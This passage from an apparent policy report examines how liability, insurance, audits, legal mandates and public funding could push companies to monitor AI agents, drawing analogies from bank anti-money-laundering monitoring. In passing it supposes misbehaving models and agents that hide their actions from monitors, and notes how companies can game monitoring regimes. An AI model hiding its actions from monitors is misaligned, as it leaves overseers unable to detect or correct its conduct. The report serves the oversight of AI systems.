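A company also escapes liability if victims can't show what caused their loss. If only one victim in ten can prove the cause, and courts award those victims exactly what they lost, the company pays for only a tenth of the harm. Courts could in principle award the successful victims ten times their losses, but they rarely know what fraction of cases went unproved.

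Complete logs help a company find faults, but they also give claimants their best evidence, so fear of lawsuits could encourage the company to keep less. One remedy is in the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers software, including AI, and lets a court presume that a product was defective if the company fails to disclose relevant evidence. EU countries must apply it to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It covers individuals' claims for injury, damage to personal property and loss of data, so a business harmed by its supplier's agent would have to rely on its contract or on other law.

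### What insurers exclude and require

Insurance could cover liability that exceeds a company's own assets, and an insurer that expects to pay claims has a reason to inspect that company's monitoring. So far, many insurers have instead excluded AI from their policies. In *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI*, Lucas (2026) reports that these exclusions are spreading through general liability policies, which cover injury and property damage, and through policies for professional mistakes. Since January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard forms for US insurers, has offered optional wording that excludes harm from generative AI.

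Older insurance policies often didn't mention AI, so a company might have had cover without knowing it, which lawyers call "silent AI". An exclusion can remove that cover when the policy renews. Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, expects disputes over the new exclusions. An exclusion for claims "arising out of" AI can be broad, because in US insurance law the phrase often requires only a loose causal link. An insurer might refuse a claim because an employee used a chatbot somewhere in the work.

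Insurers have good reason to be cautious, because one fault in a shared model can cause losses at many companies at once. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies, each with a 1% yearly chance of a $1 million loss. If the losses are independent, it can expect about ten claims a year, or $10 million. If every company uses the same model and a single fault can hit all of them, the average is still $10 million a year, but the insurer faces a 1% chance of paying $1 billion at once, a risk that more data on ordinary claims won't remove.

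Some specialist firms want to sell the missing cover and require monitoring as part of it. Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026) describes Harbor, a startup that raised $10 million to monitor all of a company's agents, block harmful calls and insure the remaining risk. The arrangement is promising because Harbor would lose its own money if its monitor missed an expensive mistake. It would lose much less if the monitor missed misconduct that cost the customer nothing, and a policy limit would cap its losses from a catastrophe, which limits its incentive to prevent one.

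Insurers also need evidence that distinguishes effective monitoring from marketing claims. Erin Kenneally, whose company DLTASKOP sells such evidence, told Hinton (2026), in *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover*, that insurers are excluding AI faster than they are covering it. According to Hinton's summary, standard cybersecurity controls did not help in 92% of AI incidents. Kenneally has a commercial interest in that conclusion, but it is plausible for agents that do damage with permissions they legitimately hold. An insurer that reused its cybersecurity questionnaire would learn little about such agents.

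Companies can also misstate their controls to cyber insurers. In 2022 the insurer Travelers sued to cancel a policy held by International Control Services, an electronics manufacturer, alleging that the company had wrongly said it used multi-factor authentication, an extra login check, across its systems. The two agreed to cancel the policy. An insurer that tests an agent monitor with planted cases before selling cover would find such misstatements earlier, and the customer would know whether it was insured.

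### What bank monitoring suggests

For decades, US law has required banks to watch for money laundering and to file a suspicious activity report when a transaction looks like a possible crime. Software scores payments, and analysts dismiss most of the alerts and report the rest to the government. A bank, like an AI developer looking for a misbehaving model, is searching for something rare and deliberately hidden, and much of the harm falls on other people.

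The Bank Policy Institute, which represents large US banks, surveyed 19 institutions about their work in 2017. The institutions spent about $2.4 billion, employed more than 14,000 people, reviewed about 16 million alerts and filed about 640,000 reports, or one for every 25 alerts. At the median bank, law enforcement followed up on 4% of reports. If that rate held for the whole group, about one alert in 600 led to a follow-up.

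Banks would like lighter rules, so they have an interest in making the reports look useless. But in 2020 the US Government Accountability Office estimated that 72% of staff at six federal law enforcement agencies had used banks' reports in investigations between 2015 and 2018. Investigators can search old reports without contacting the bank that filed them, so a low follow-up rate understates the reports' value. Compliance cost the 11 banks the office examined between 0.4% and 2.4% of their operating expenses.

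After fifty years, governments still can't say with much confidence whether all this reduces crime. Ronald Pol, a researcher who studies money-laundering policy, estimated in 2020 that authorities recover less than 0.1% of criminal proceeds. Nobody can measure total criminal proceeds well, and the recovery rate leaves out crimes that monitoring deterred, so the true benefit could be considerably higher.

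#### Penalties and unnecessary reports

The economist Előd Takáts showed in 2011 how heavy fines can make banks' reports less useful, a problem he compared to crying wolf. Suppose a report costs $50 to file and the fine for failing to report a criminal transaction is $1 million. The bank saves money, on average, by reporting any transaction with more than a 1-in-20,000 chance of being criminal. The serious cases are then hard to find among the harmless ones, and the government loses the benefit of the bank's judgement.

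An AI incident law could have the same effect if it heavily penalized companies for missing reports but not for filing unnecessary ones. Developers would send regulators thousands of reports about harmless events, and a regulator with 20 analysts would face the false-alarm problem that deployers already have. A better rule would set a clear threshold for reporting, limit the penalty for honest mistakes, and require the regulator to tell companies which reports proved useful. Banks have long complained that they seldom get this feedback.

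#### Monitoring that covered 8% of the volume

A duty to monitor also doesn't guarantee that a company monitors everything it should. In October 2024 TD Bank pleaded guilty in the United States and agreed to pay about $3 billion in penalties. Prosecutors found that between January 2018 and April 2024 its automated system had not monitored 92% of transaction volume, worth about $18.3 trillion. The bank had left out whole types of payment, including all domestic transfers through one of the main US payment networks. Managers had held compliance budgets flat while the business grew. Three money laundering networks moved more than $670 million through the bank's accounts.

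TD Bank had a monitoring programme, compliance staff and regular alerts throughout this period. A reviewer who checked only whether analysts handled those alerts correctly could have rated the bank well, because the unmonitored payments never produced any alerts. An AI company could leave a similar gap by monitoring its public products thoroughly but not its internal agents or low-priority API traffic. An inspector could find the gap by comparing the company's bills with its monitoring records, much as a deployer does to find gaps in its logs.

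Mandated AI monitoring should be more useful than money laundering controls, if regulators take advantage of three differences. A bank gains little when it catches a launderer, while a company that monitors its agents also catches mistakes that cost it money. A developer can sometimes retrain a misbehaving model, an option banks don't have with criminals. Regulators can also test AI monitoring more easily, because they can send thousands of planted cases through it without moving real money.

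The EU Act could lead to effective monitoring or just to well-written plans, depending on how it is enforced. It requires providers to have a documented plan and to collect data "actively and systematically", but it sets no minimum recall. Inspectors who only read the plan would encourage providers to write good plans. The Act also treats banks and other financial institutions that deploy AI as fulfilling the monitoring duty if they follow existing rules on internal governance, so their supervisors could easily apply old habits to AI monitoring.

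### Comparing the options

| Option | Who pays | Behaviour it rewards | How companies can game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal mandate | The company, and its customers through prices; taxpayers fund inspectors | Meeting the written rule | Keep thin logs, leave traffic out, or argue that a system isn't high-risk |
| Outside audit | The audited company, or a shared pool | Passing the auditor's tests | Choose a lenient auditor, narrow the scope, or prepare for known tests |
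| Liability | The company after harm occurs, up to its assets | Preventing harm that victims can prove | Keep few records, or run risky agents through a subsidiary with little money |
| Insurance | The company through premiums; the insurer up to the policy limit | Reducing claims that the insurer can price | Overstate controls; insurers can exclude the hardest risks |
| Public funding of shared tools | Taxpayers, or developers through a levy | Building tools that no single company would fund | Tune monitors to public tests, or cut private spending to match the subsidy |

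Audits work better when the audited company doesn't choose the auditor. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) tested this in a two-year experiment with 473 industrial plants in Gujarat, India. Normally, each plant hired and paid the firm that measured its pollution. For some plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant had met the standard, and the plants reduced their pollution.

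Under the White House accord, each AI company hires its own auditor. Assigning auditors at random would be difficult now, because few organisations have the skill or the security clearance to test a leading developer's monitoring. But a central fund could pay the auditors, and a second team could repeat a sample of their tests without warning. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company insures AI agents, so it benefits from demand for assurance. It recommends that financial institutions consider outside assessment when a system has substantial autonomy or when they can't obtain the evidence themselves. Both conditions are common among deployers that rent their models.

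Public money is best suited to the test cases that companies can't write for themselves. Suppose it costs $5 million a year to maintain realistic, secret examples of agents hiding their actions. No travel company would pay that to test a $1,500-a-day check, but 1,000 companies splitting the cost would pay $5,000 each. A levy of 0.1% on model spending would cost the example deployment $73,000 a year, compared with about $4.5 million for its own monitoring. A government could also require developers to open their systems to these tests before selling to public agencies.

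Liability and insurance can provide most of the incentive to monitor for ordinary mistakes, since victims notice the harm and insurers can price it. Hidden or catastrophic misconduct needs a legal duty to monitor, backed by surprise tests, because courts and insurers can't be relied on to detect it in time or compensate for all the harm. Self-hosted open-weight models are the hardest case for every option. The developer makes no sale that a government could tax and sees no traffic that an auditor could test, so the duty has to fall on whoever runs the model, and inspectors would first have to identify that operator.
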